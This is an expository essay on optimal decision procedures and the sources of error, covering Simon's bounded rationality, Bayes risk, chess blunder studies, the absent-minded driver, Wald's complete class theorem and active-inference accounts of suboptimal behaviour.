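# Optimal decision procedures, interrupted deliberation and decision noise

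## Objectives, procedures and three ways a choice can go wrong

An optimal decision procedure is one that always returns an option with the best attainable value of some stated objective, such as expected profit. Economists, decision theorists and designers of artificial intelligence have long used such a procedure as their model of a rational agent. The procedure never makes a mistake by the standard of its own objective, but people, firms and machines often make mistakes. Theorists who want to explain or build an agent that errs usually use one of two devices. Under interrupted deliberation, the agent stops computing while more computation could still change its answer, whether because it chose to stop, reached a deadline or was cut off from outside. Under decision noise, a random element sometimes makes the agent take an option other than the one it ranks first.

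Whether either device describes real mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake, and that takes some vocabulary.

### Options and expected utility

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, and its options are the things it can choose between, such as taking the bus or a taxi, or investing in one portfolio or another. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Under uncertainty, the distances between these numbers matter as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one gamble offers an even chance of two prizes with utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and another offers an even chance of two prizes with utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which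 is higher than the first's.

The usual way of fixing the distances goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, then offer her a choice between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery for a trip to either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so 1, 4 and 5 would work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1.

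Expected utility extends this to any option with uncertain results. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under that option, and add up:

EU(x) = Σ P(s | x) × U(s)

where x is the option and s runs over the outcomes it might have.

Suppose an agent has to cross a town by one of three routes, A, B and C, with expected utilities of 10, 9 and 4. Route A has a utility of 12 when the road is clear, which it is nine days in ten, and −8 when there is an accident, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10. Routes B and C have certain utilities of 9 and 4.

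A policy is a rule that determines what the agent will do in every situation it may face. For a single choice, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) defines a policy as a probability for each option. A policy that takes route A half the time and route B half the time is worth 9.5, the average of the two routes' values. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so no mixture of routes is worth more than always taking A.

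### The objective and the procedure

The objective defines which option is best, and the procedure is the computation that searches for that option. The two are easy to confuse because an agent facing a small problem can evaluate every option. In the procedure Ortega and colleagues describe for doing this, the agent holds the first candidate and evaluates the others in turn, switching to a new one whenever it scores at least as well as the one held. At the end of the list, it returns the candidate it holds. This requires one evaluation per candidate, so the number grows from three for three routes to a million for a million policies.

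An agent with the same objective as the exhaustive searcher could use a procedure that takes less computation. It might pick two of the three routes at random, evaluate those and take the better one. Two of the three possible pairs contain A, so this agent takes A two times in three and B the rest of the time. On average, it does slightly worse than the exhaustive searcher.

One can also hold the procedure fixed and change the objective. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), set out several textbook rules that differ in this way. One is to maximise expected value, which picks A. Another, the max-min rule, rates each option by its worst possible outcome. By that rule A scores −8, B scores 9 and C scores 4, so the best route is B. An onlooker who sees the agent take route B therefore cannot tell whether it has made a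 mistake without knowing its objective. The agent in the example aims to maximise expected value, so its best route is A.

Economists tend to speak of maximising a utility, statisticians and engineers of minimising a loss. These are the same task with the sign changed: whichever option has the highest U also has the lowest −U. Adding a constant to every option makes no difference to the ranking either, so it is convenient to measure the loss of a choice as its shortfall from the best one available:

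L(x) = max U − U(x)

where U now stands for the expected value of an option. Route A has a loss of 0, B costs 1 and C costs 6. A loss of zero means only that nothing better was on offer. Three dreadful routes worth −10, −11 and −16 would give the same three losses.

Two agents can also have the same average loss but make different kinds of mistakes. An agent that takes B on half its trips and A on the rest loses 0.5 per trip on average, as does an agent that takes C on one trip in twelve and A on the rest. The first makes frequent, small mistakes and the second makes rare, large ones, so a theory of error that fits one may fit the other badly.

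### Error, bad luck and the wrong map

Suppose that the agent takes B, although it could have worked out from its map and the traffic reports that A was worth 10. This is a decision error, meaning that the agent chose an option that scores worse, on its own objective and information, than another it could have had. The error could have at least two causes, which an observer who sees only the chosen route can't tell apart. Simon distinguished the options open to an agent from the possibly smaller set that it considers, and the agent may have compared only B and C before it ran out of time and left. Alternatively, it may have evaluated all three routes, ranked A first and still taken B.

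The words "could have worked out" in that definition set no limit on how much work this might take. Leonard Savage, who did much to found modern expected utility theory, gave an extreme example in 1967 (the passage appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Someone has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things she already knows, and the theory tells people to act on everything that follows from what they know. To comply fully, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and "some even laudable". A wrong guess is still a decision error as defined above, but whether it deserves any blame depends on how much work the right answer would have taken.

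If the agent takes A and has an accident, it gets −8, where B would have given it 9. The outcome is bad, but the agent made no decision error, because nothing it knew made B the better bet. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a visit to the doctor, which may catch a disease early or waste the fee. The patient has to decide before knowing which. Conversely, on one day in ten, an agent that wrongly takes B does better than it would have done on A. Anyone who judges decisions by their results will therefore approve some errors and reject some sound choices. An observer can correct for this by averaging over hundreds of trips, but can learn very little from a single trip.

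The map may also be out of date. Suppose a bridge on route A closed last month, and the detour reduces the real value of A to 3. The agent doesn't know this, so it correctly computes 10, 9 and 4 from the map and takes A, which is now the worst of the three routes. This is a specification error, a fault in the objective or in the model of the world from which the procedure starts. Unlike an accident, it will recur on every trip until somebody corrects the map. More thinking does not help, as it would with a decision error, because the agent would still choose A from the old map.

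Objectives can be inaccurate in the same way as maps. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the programme's aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and the supervision of play. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. Neither could trace how a dollar spent on maintenance or supervision served the common aim, so each judged spending by a nearer goal that he could observe. Either could have pursued that substitute goal flawlessly and still served the shared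 aim badly.

### Bounded rationality

Simon had wondered in Milwaukee why the two officials did not balance the marginal return on maintenance against the marginal return on supervision, as his economics books suggested. He concluded that they couldn't. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) and in papers of 1955 and 1956, he argued more generally against the economists' ideal agent, which knows every option, can compute the consequences of each and can rank them all on one consistent scale. Real agents lack the time, memory and information for that. In chess, for example, Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked only for lines that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. Computers are faster but have limits of the same kind. The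 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes, in *Computational Limits*, that there may be little use in taking ten minutes to work out the best thing to have done ten minutes ago. In 1957 Simon named rational behaviour within such limits bounded rationality.

He proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimisation. The agent sets an aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough, then examines options in whatever order they turn up and takes the first that meets the standard. With experience, the agent raises the level when good options are easy to find and lowers it when they are scarce. Suppose the agent in the example has an aspiration level of 8 and examines the routes in the order C, B, A. It rejects C, accepts B and stops without learning what A was worth. If A had come first, the agent would have taken A under the same rule.

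This agent has made a decision error by the standard of expected value, with a loss of 1. Simon anticipated this objection with the example of a house seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 very satisfactory but would surely prefer $25,000. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also argued that a crude scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a fair approximation to a finer one. A and B tie on the crude scale, so taking B is not an error by that standard. This second reply changes the objective, and a critic who cares about the finer scale need not accept it.

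Search can be made part of maximisation by treating it as one more cost, as the economist George Stigler did in 1961. The agent keeps searching until the expense of another look equals the expected gain from it. Simon had already shown in 1956 that the two could be combined this way, using the sale of a house as his example, but he did not think this answered the objection to the ideal agent. To stop at the right moment, the agent has to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation that was already too complex for exact optimisation.

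Simon's work with companies led him to a more practical view. With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, he studied how a firm should set production and employment when future orders are uncertain. The full problem required too much computation to solve. If all the firm's costs are assumed to be quadratic, however, the best rule is a linear formula, and the only information it needs about future sales is their expected values. The formula is optimal for a firm with quadratic costs but at best satisfactory for the real firm. The alternative was to keep more of the real firm in the model and settle for a plan that was good enough. In the road example, a planner can simplify the map until the best route on it is easy to compute, or keep the detailed map and stop at the first decent route. The first approach avoids decision error but introduces specification error, and the second does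 the opposite. Simon thought that neither was better in general.

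## Why an optimal procedure cannot err by its own standard

An agent that simplifies its map and then finds the best route on it makes no decision error, however poor the map. This follows from four premises:

1. A decision error is the choice of an option that scores worse, on the agent's own objective and information, than another available option.
2. The agent's procedure, if it runs to the end without slips, returns an option that no other available option beats.
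3. The computation does run to the end, and it is exact.
4. The agent carries out the option that the procedure returns.

Such an agent takes the route its procedure returns, and the procedure returns a route only if no other route scores higher. Taking route B would be an error only if some other route scored higher than B, so an agent that takes B has not made an error.

The conclusion follows almost by definition, and it does not establish whether the agent does well in the world. It is more useful in reverse, because if an agent has made a decision error, then its procedure was not optimal, its computation was unfinished or inexact, or it did something other than what it had computed. Anyone modeling mistakes has to choose among these explanations.

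Simon's satisficer, which accepts the first route worth at least 8, does not use an optimal procedure. An agent that interrupts its deliberation may have one but does not let it finish. Decision noise in the evaluations makes the computation inexact, while noise added afterwards makes the agent depart from the option it ranked first. A programmer who weakens a chess program on purpose can use any of these methods. Bad luck and specification errors, by contrast, are compatible with all four premises. For example, the agent with the out-of-date map satisfies all four as it drives towards the closed bridge. A critic can also change the objective until a mistake counts as optimal, but that only changes what counts as an error.

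### Right decisions that turn out badly

A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a 10% chance of being ill. A missed case carries a loss of 100, needless treatment a loss of 5, and either correct decision a loss of zero. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 without treatment and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 with it, so the doctor should treat. Among 1,000 such patients, 900 treatments prove needless, but this doesn't show that the doctor was careless, because treating nobody would raise the total loss from 4,500 to 10,000. With these losses, treatment is the better choice whenever the chance of illness exceeds 5 in 105, or about 4.8%.

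If the 10% figure is all the doctor knows, no rule can get the expected loss below 4.5 per patient. Statisticians call the lowest expected loss that any rule can attain with given information the Bayes risk. When the loss is simply the share of wrong answers, they call it the Bayes error, or irreducible error. To calculate it, take each thing the agent might observe, find the option with the lowest expected cost given that observation, and average those costs over the observations:

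R* = Σₒ P(o) × minₓ Σₛ P(s | o) × C(x, s)

where o is an observation, x an option, s the true state of the patient and C the cost.

The error is irreducible only given the available information. Suppose a blood test shows that a fifth of the patients have a 42% chance of illness and the rest have a 2% chance. The doctor now treats only the high-risk patients, at an expected loss of 0.58 × 5 = 2.9 each, and accepts an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 on each of the others. The average expected loss falls from 4.5 to about 2.2, which further thought about the original 10% could not have achieved. The doctor will now miss an average of one case in every fifty untreated patients. Treating everyone would have caught these cases, but missing them isn't a decision error either.

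### Chess endgames with known answers

Outside invented examples, people rarely know how well a perfect decision-maker would have done, so they can't tell how much of a loss was avoidable. Chess endgames are an exception. Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position has a definite result under best play by both sides, either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Game theorists call this the minimax value of the position. No computer can find it for most positions, but programmers have worked it out for all positions with few pieces. They work backwards from finished games, such as checkmates, and store the results in a database called a tablebase. A program that looks up its moves there satisfies all four premises and never throws away a win or a draw.

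Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to judge real players' moves in positions with up to six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the minimax value for the player who made it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Ordinary chess programs outplay every human but were unsuitable for this purpose, because they may prefer one move to another that leads to the same result. The study drew 24.6 million decisions from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server, and 880,000 from about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players.

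To measure difficulty, the researchers divided the number of blunders available in a position by the number of legal moves. They called this ratio the blunder potential, and it is exactly the rate at which a player who moved at random would blunder. Real players did much better. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, the following formula roughly matches how often people blundered:

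blunder rate = b / (b + c(n − b))

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the elite. In a position where half the moves are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite.

Stronger players blundered less, but the position mattered more than the player. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, a 0.2 rise in blunder potential affected blundering more than a 600-point difference in rating, although a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more than weaker ones. Deliberate risk-taking could not explain this, because in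 the examples the player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

The time players had left affected their blunder rate less than one might expect. In games that allowed each player three minutes in total, the rate rose sharply in the last few seconds but was nearly flat for players with more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position. People probably think longest when they don't know what to do, so this is not evidence that thinking does harm.

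Anderson and colleagues also tried to predict blunders in a sample of 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions based on measures of difficulty were right 75% of the time, compared with 55% for players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve the predictions. Part of the advantage of difficulty is arithmetic, since the blunder potential would also predict the mistakes of a player who moved at random. When the researchers compared decisions within each of 25 common positions, predictions based on ratings alone were right 62% of the time.

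### Lost positions

The study left out positions in which the player to move was already losing. The minimax value cannot get any worse there, so no move counts as a blunder. By that standard, walking into checkmate on the next move is as good as setting a devious trap, though few chess players would agree.

Suppose a losing player can choose between a trap, after which only 1 of the opponent's 20 replies keeps the win, and a plain move, after which 19 of the 20 do. With c at 15, the formula for blunders suggests that an amateur opponent would give up the win 56% of the time after the trap but only about once in 290 games after the plain move.

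Both moves are optimal if the objective is the minimax value, but the plain move is a serious decision error if the objective is the expected result against this opponent. Minimax assumes an opponent who never errs, so a player who relies on it against a beginner has the wrong model of the game, which is a specification error. The alternative requires a guess about how the opponent will err, and the guess may be wrong. In a lost position, a wrong guess can't worsen the minimax value, because every move loses against perfect play. Likewise, a player with several moves that preserve a draw can pick the one most awkward for the opponent without giving up the draw. Chess researchers call this speculative play, and Anderson and colleagues noted that one could use it to define a softer kind of blunder. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) similarly reports a reproducible skew in the results of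 human games from positions that chess programs rate as equal.

### Random choice by a lone agent

As with the routes, no mixture of options is worth more than the best option in it, because expected utility is linear in the choice probabilities:

EU(δ) = Σ δ(x) × EU(x)

where δ(x) is the probability of choosing option x. Taking route A with probability p and route B otherwise, for example, is worth 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p, which is greatest when p is 1. The philosopher Thomas Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, points out that a weaker condition is enough to make randomising useless. The value of a mixture must never exceed the weighted average of the values of its parts, a property that mathematicians call convexity. Anyone who wants to show that randomising is strictly better has to find a case that breaks it.

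An agent that decides between A and B by tossing a fair coin makes a decision error with a loss of 0.5. This is true even when the coin lands on A, because the agent chose the toss, not A. If two options tie for best, like the two equal piles of hay in the legend of the donkey, tossing a coin is exactly as good as choosing one directly.

People seem to mix their predictions when they shouldn't. In one experiment that readers of the forum post *lawful uncertainty* discussed, subjects earned a nickel for each correct prediction over a thousand trials, yet they predicted the more common event only 76% of the time. If that event occurs on 70% of trials, always predicting it is right 70% of the time, while predicting it on a random 76% of trials is right only about 60% of the time. The subjects may, however, have been looking for a pattern rather than choosing at random.

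### Opponents who anticipate the agent

The linear formula assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. An opponent who can anticipate the agent breaks that assumption. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each lay down a coin. Ann wins a point from Bob if the coins match, and he wins one from her if they differ. If Ann plays heads with probability q and Bob works out q, he will choose whichever side is worse for her, and her expected result is −|2q − 1|. She loses every time if she always plays the same side, and she breaks even on average if q is 1/2.

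The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2020) argues in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that Ann benefits here from Bob's uncertainty about her move, not from her own. If she believed Bob would play heads 60% of the time whatever she did, the linear formula would apply again and she should always play heads. She may also be able to keep an opponent guessing without tossing anything. To illustrate this, Zollman simplifies a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. In his version, each player stakes $1 and receives a card with a number between 0 and 1. The responder's card lies face up, but only the bettor sees her own card. She may bet $2 or nothing.

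If the responder's card is 0.6, the bettor should bet with every winning card and bluff with a third of her losing ones. She could roll a die whenever she holds a losing card, but bluffing with every card below 0.2 and none between 0.2 and 0.6 works just as well. The responder faces the same uncertainty with either method, but with the second the bettor always knows what she will do.

### The absent-minded driver

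The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a case in which randomising helps an agent who has no opponent. A driver leaves a bar and has to take the second of two exits to get home. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second 4, and driving past both 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other, so he can't follow a plan of taking the second. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1.

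Now let him continue with probability p at each exit. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so his expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p = 2/3. At that point the expected utility is 4/3, higher than under either fixed plan. The formula is not linear in p because the driver uses the same probability twice. If he tossed one coin at the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing, his expected utility could not exceed 1, because neither plan takes him home.

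Once on the road, though, the driver may want to change his mind. If he planned always to continue, he will think any exit he reaches is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving there is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Futility Closet's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (2016) notes that this is twice the payoff of going straight, yet he has learned nothing significant since making the plan.

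Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and on the road do differ, but that there is no inconsistency. The arithmetic for the best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3, supports them. A driver following this plan reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he should assign a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the first exit, his plan for the second is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing is therefore worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

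This calculation assumes that what he does now has no effect on what he does at the other exit. If he thinks a change of mind would apply at both exits, and keeps his belief of 3/5, he will prefer to continue with probability 1/3, and the conflict returns. But that belief came from the plan he is now giving up, so it is doubtful that he is entitled to keep it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) told their critics, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, that they had set out to expose flaws in the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall.

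### Icard's two reasons to randomise

Icard argues that an agent can have two good reasons to randomise. One is that it has run out of time to think and the best option it has found so far involves randomising. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to work out which way the goalkeeper will dive, but choosing a side at random guarantees him an even chance of picking the right one. This is compatible with the view of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, that every randomised method has a better non-random alternative that uses the same data but takes more thought.

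The other reason is limited memory, and here Jaynes's claim fails. Icard imagines an agent that has to guess which of two equally likely coins it is watching, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. The agent has only two memory states, one for each guess. Its best strategy without randomness is to guess the 99% coin until it sees tails and then switch permanently. After 100 tosses it is right about 68% of the time, but even the 99% coin lands tails eventually, so by 500 tosses the agent is barely better than chance. If it instead returns to its original guess with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees heads, it is right at least 77% of the time at any point after the first few dozen tosses. No fixed rule with two states does as well, so even unlimited time to think would not make up for the lack of randomness.

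In a second example, a driver will meet 35 stop signs at empty crossings. Each sign has a 10% chance of being watched by a police officer, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1ᴷ in wear on the car, so each stop costs more than the last. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow this plan, because he can't keep track of how many he has skipped. His expected cost is 28.1 if he always stops, 71 if he always skips, and 27.4 if he skips each sign with probability 0.1. For this driver an optimal procedure would return a random policy, so an observer who saw him stop at one sign and skip the next could not conclude that he had erred at either.

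Icard finds some support in Machado's 1993 experiment on pigeons. The birds earned food for pecking two keys, left and right, in sequences that used every short pattern equally often. When the task was to balance patterns of two pecks, they learned the ideal cycle of left, left, right, right. Balancing patterns of three requires a cycle of eight pecks, and no bird found it. Almost all eventually pecked in sequences that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tossing. Icard acknowledges that the longer cycle is hard both to discover and to remember, so both of his reasons may apply.

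Zollman accepts the argument from memory and calls the absent-minded driver perhaps the strongest case for randomising, but he adds that it isn't really a case for mixing, since the coin lets the driver reach a result that neither fixed plan can produce. He objects to randomising in general because an agent who prefers a coin toss to one of its options will be disappointed when the coin selects that option, and will want to toss again. He thinks the driver has a related problem. In his version the payoffs are 0, 3 and 1, the best plan is to turn off with probability 1/4, and its expected utility at the outset is 9/8. Once the driver is on the road, turning off at once is worth 9/7. Zollman takes this to be more than the plan is worth, but given the same beliefs about where she is, keeping to the plan is also worth 9/7, so this driver has no reason to regret it.

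Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, defends coin tossing for a different reason: people feel less regret about a bad result when chance chose it. Suppose one of two restaurants is worth 10 to a diner and the other 5, and she is 51% confident that A is the better one. Choosing A is worth 7.55 and tossing a coin is worth 7.5, so the toss is the better choice if it reduces her expected regret by more than 0.05. The linear formula doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a meal is worth the same however the diner came to choose it. Once her regret counts as part of the result, tossing the coin is a separate option with its own value, and she can choose it without error.

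## Does minimising an objective remove imperfection?

Counting regret as part of the result made the diner's coin toss a sound choice instead of a mistake, although her behaviour was the same. An agent that minimises its objective exactly has no shortfall on that objective, but it can still be imperfect. The objective or the agent's model of the world may be faulty, and the objective may leave out the time and other resources that the computation uses.

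### Better optimisation with a faulty map

Suppose again that the bridge on route A has closed, so A is worth only 3, but the agent's map still values it at 10. The table compares three procedures the agent might use with this map.

| Procedure | Average value on the map | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a route at random | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Evaluate two routes at random and take the better | 9.67 | 5 |
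| Evaluate all three and take the best | 10 | 3 |

Procedures lower in the table do better according to the map but worse in reality, because the first two agents take route B a third of the time by luck and the exhaustive searcher never takes it.

The harm depends on which route the map gets wrong. If the closed bridge were on route C, so that C was worth 1 instead of 4, the exhaustive searcher would still take A and lose nothing. But an exact optimiser always takes the route with the highest figure on the map, and a route is more likely to have the highest figure if its value is overstated, so thorough search tends to pick overrated routes.

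The exhaustive searcher also makes the same mistake on every trip. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (2022) separates errors into bias, a systematic deviation from the truth that a wrong model of the world can cause, and variability, the differences between judgements of the same problem on different occasions. A better optimiser removes the variability that comes from careless search but leaves the bias. This may at least make the fault easier to find, since a hundred trips that all return 3 instead of 10 are clearer evidence of a faulty map than a hundred scattered results.

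### An objective for any policy

The exhaustive searcher's objective was fixed before it set off. An observer who sees only what an agent does can work in the other direction and look for an objective that its behaviour optimises. As Ortega and colleagues point out in a footnote, this search always succeeds. If an agent always takes route C, assign a utility of 1 to C and 0 to the others. If it takes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, no utilities for the separate routes will make that mixture better than every alternative, because expected utility is linear. An objective for the policy as a whole will do it, however:

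L(δ) = (δ(A) − 0.6)² + (δ(B) − 0.3)² + (δ(C) − 0.1)²

where δ(x) is again the probability of taking route x. The loss is zero for this agent's policy and positive for any other, so the agent minimises it exactly.

Even so, Ortega and colleagues prefer to describe agents by their objectives. They argue that an objective ranks the alternatives and so explains why the agent preferred one policy to another. This is a good reason when the objective comes from something other than the agent's behaviour. But the formula above contains only three percentages copied from that behaviour, so it explains no more than a list of them would.

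Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, made a similar complaint about theories in which agents maximise value. They argued that the explanation is circular if value is simply whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They proposed replacing the value function with the agent's prior beliefs about the states it will occupy, which the agent then acts to make true. They showed that such beliefs can specify any optimal policy. But a theorist who picks the beliefs to fit the behaviour faces the same circularity. Friston and colleagues tried to avoid this by deriving the beliefs from a general requirement to minimise uncertainty.

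### The complete class theorem

Researchers who describe behaviour this way often appeal to a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A rule's risk in a given state of the world is its expected loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

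In the simplest version of the theorem, there are finitely many states, options and observations, and the agent may randomise. Every admissible rule then minimises expected loss for some prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to the states before the agent observes anything. The rules that are optimal for some prior form a "complete class" because, for any rule outside the class, some rule inside it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are optimal for a prior.

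Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the bridge on route A is open, and so whether A is worth 10 or 3. An agent that gives the open bridge a probability of p values route A at

10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p

which exceeds the 9 it would get from route B when p is greater than 6/7. Taking A is therefore optimal for an agent that is 90% sure the bridge is open. But no value of p makes C the best route, because B is better in both states. Taking C is inadmissible, and the theorem supplies no prior that would justify it.

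Some authors leave out this condition. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (2023) takes the theorem to suggest that any behaviour is optimal under some prior. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, make the same claim for any behaviour that a loss function can describe. To cover the agent that takes C, they would have to add a state in which A and B are both closed, or change the losses so that the scenery on C makes up for the delay. Freely adding states and changing losses can justify any choice, but this is the redescription argument again and does not depend on Wald's theorem.

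Even when a suitable prior exists, it is not unique. An agent that is 90% sure the bridge is open values A at 9.3. An agent that thinks the chance is 50%, but would get 16 from A if the bridge is open, values A at 9.5. Both take A, so we can't infer their beliefs and utilities from that choice.

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) distinguishes models that describe what an agent does while reasoning from "as if" models, which only reproduce its behaviour. Wald's theorem supports only an "as if" model, so it does not show that the agent has the prior in its head or calculates with it.

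Admissibility is also a low standard. Always taking A, whatever the traffic reports say, is optimal for an agent that is certain the bridge is open. If the reports sometimes wrongly describe an open bridge as closed, no rule that follows them can dominate this one, because following them will sometimes send the agent along B when A was better.

### Error as sound reasoning from wrong assumptions

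The idea that mistakes come from wrong assumptions has better support in neuroscience than in these theorems. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued that when an animal responds differently to the same stimulus in a complex task, most of the variation comes from wrong assumptions and crude approximations. Neuroscientists usually attribute such variation to noise in the nervous system.

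They imagine a politician who receives two polls of her approval rating each week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the polls weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If she assumes the samples are the same size, she will take a simple average. If her true rating stays at 60%, the correctly weighted estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and the simple averages have one of about 2.6. Her calculation contains no randomness, but her estimates vary more because she gives too much weight to the small poll, which has the larger sampling error.

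In another of their examples, two detectors judge which way a striped patch is tilted in a slightly noisy image. One responds best to stripes of the correct width and the other to stripes half as wide. The second detector's responses vary 54 times as much as the first's. Neither detector's responses would vary if the image had no noise, so the second detector amplifies noise already in the image.

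Beck and colleagues also simulated a network of neurons that combines sight and sound to locate an object. Adding neurons averaged out the noise in individual cells but did not help when the network gave too much weight to the less reliable sense. A bad approximation can also cause errors without any internal noise. For example, a program that uses straight lines to approximate how the image of a handwritten 2 changes as it rotates will mistake the same rotated 2s for 3s every time.

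They thought the brain had to make severe approximations. Mammals have about a thousand types of smell receptor and can recognise tens of thousands of odours. The time needed to work out exactly which odours are present grows exponentially with the number of possible odours.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues make a similar argument using active inference. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025) describes this as a theory in which an agent uses an internal model of its environment to infer the causes of what it perceives and to choose actions that bring about observations it prefers. Schwartenbeck and colleagues distinguish failures of inference from failures of the model, and suggest that many psychiatric patients reason correctly from a bad model.

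In their example game, a player receives an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and can accept it or wait. Waiting may bring an offer of 80 pence, but it may also leave the player with nothing, and the odds get worse with each round. Suppose a player has an offer of 20 pence and will accept whatever is on the table after one more round. If he thinks waiting has a 30% chance of bringing the high offer and a 20% chance of losing everything, he values it at 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 34 pence, so he waits. If he thinks the chances are 10% and 70%, he values waiting at 12 pence and accepts at once. He reasons correctly in both cases, but at least one set of beliefs is wrong.

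In simulations, agents that overestimated the risk of losing the offer accepted early. Agents with little confidence that their plans would succeed also accepted early, but at more variable times. Schwartenbeck and colleagues linked the first pattern to the anxiety found in obsessive-compulsive disorder, and suggested that people with addictions might combine low confidence with too little fear of loss. A doctor who measured only how far each patient fell short of the best score might therefore miss a difference that mattered for treatment. These ideas had not yet been tested on patients.

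The two groups use different names for the same kind of mistake. Beck and colleagues call the politician's average suboptimal inference, whereas Schwartenbeck and colleagues would call it optimal inference from a suboptimal model. Her average is exactly right if the samples are equal. It is harder to call inference optimal when an agent has the right model but uses a rough approximation to save time. The confidence parameter in the gambling simulations raises another doubt. It also controls how random the agent's choices are, so an agent with low confidence in its plans looks much like one with decision noise from the outside.

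### What would count against it

The main objection to this approach is that it can explain too much. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014), which itself favours active inference, calls this "the embarrassment of Bayesian riches". Any behaviour is optimal for some combination of prior beliefs and utilities, yet some behaviour surely results from broken inference, as in dementia or drug-induced psychosis. Observed behaviour is no evidence for a theory that could have explained the opposite behaviour equally well.

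Supporters can reply that the theory makes risky predictions once they fix the beliefs and the objective independently of the behaviour they want to explain. Suppose a researcher reads an agent's old map and predicts that the agent will take route A. She then corrects the map and predicts that the agent will switch to route B. If the agent keeps taking route A, her account is wrong, and she would be giving up the test if she invented a preference for route A to save it.

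Beck and colleagues proposed a test of this kind for eye movements. When monkeys follow a moving dot with their eyes, errors in their sensory estimates of its motion account for about 92% of the variation in how they track it. If these errors arise because the visual system makes assumptions that suit natural images better than dots, they should account for less of the variation when the monkeys track a stimulus that carries as much information but fits those assumptions better. If the errors come from internal noise, changing the stimulus should make little difference.

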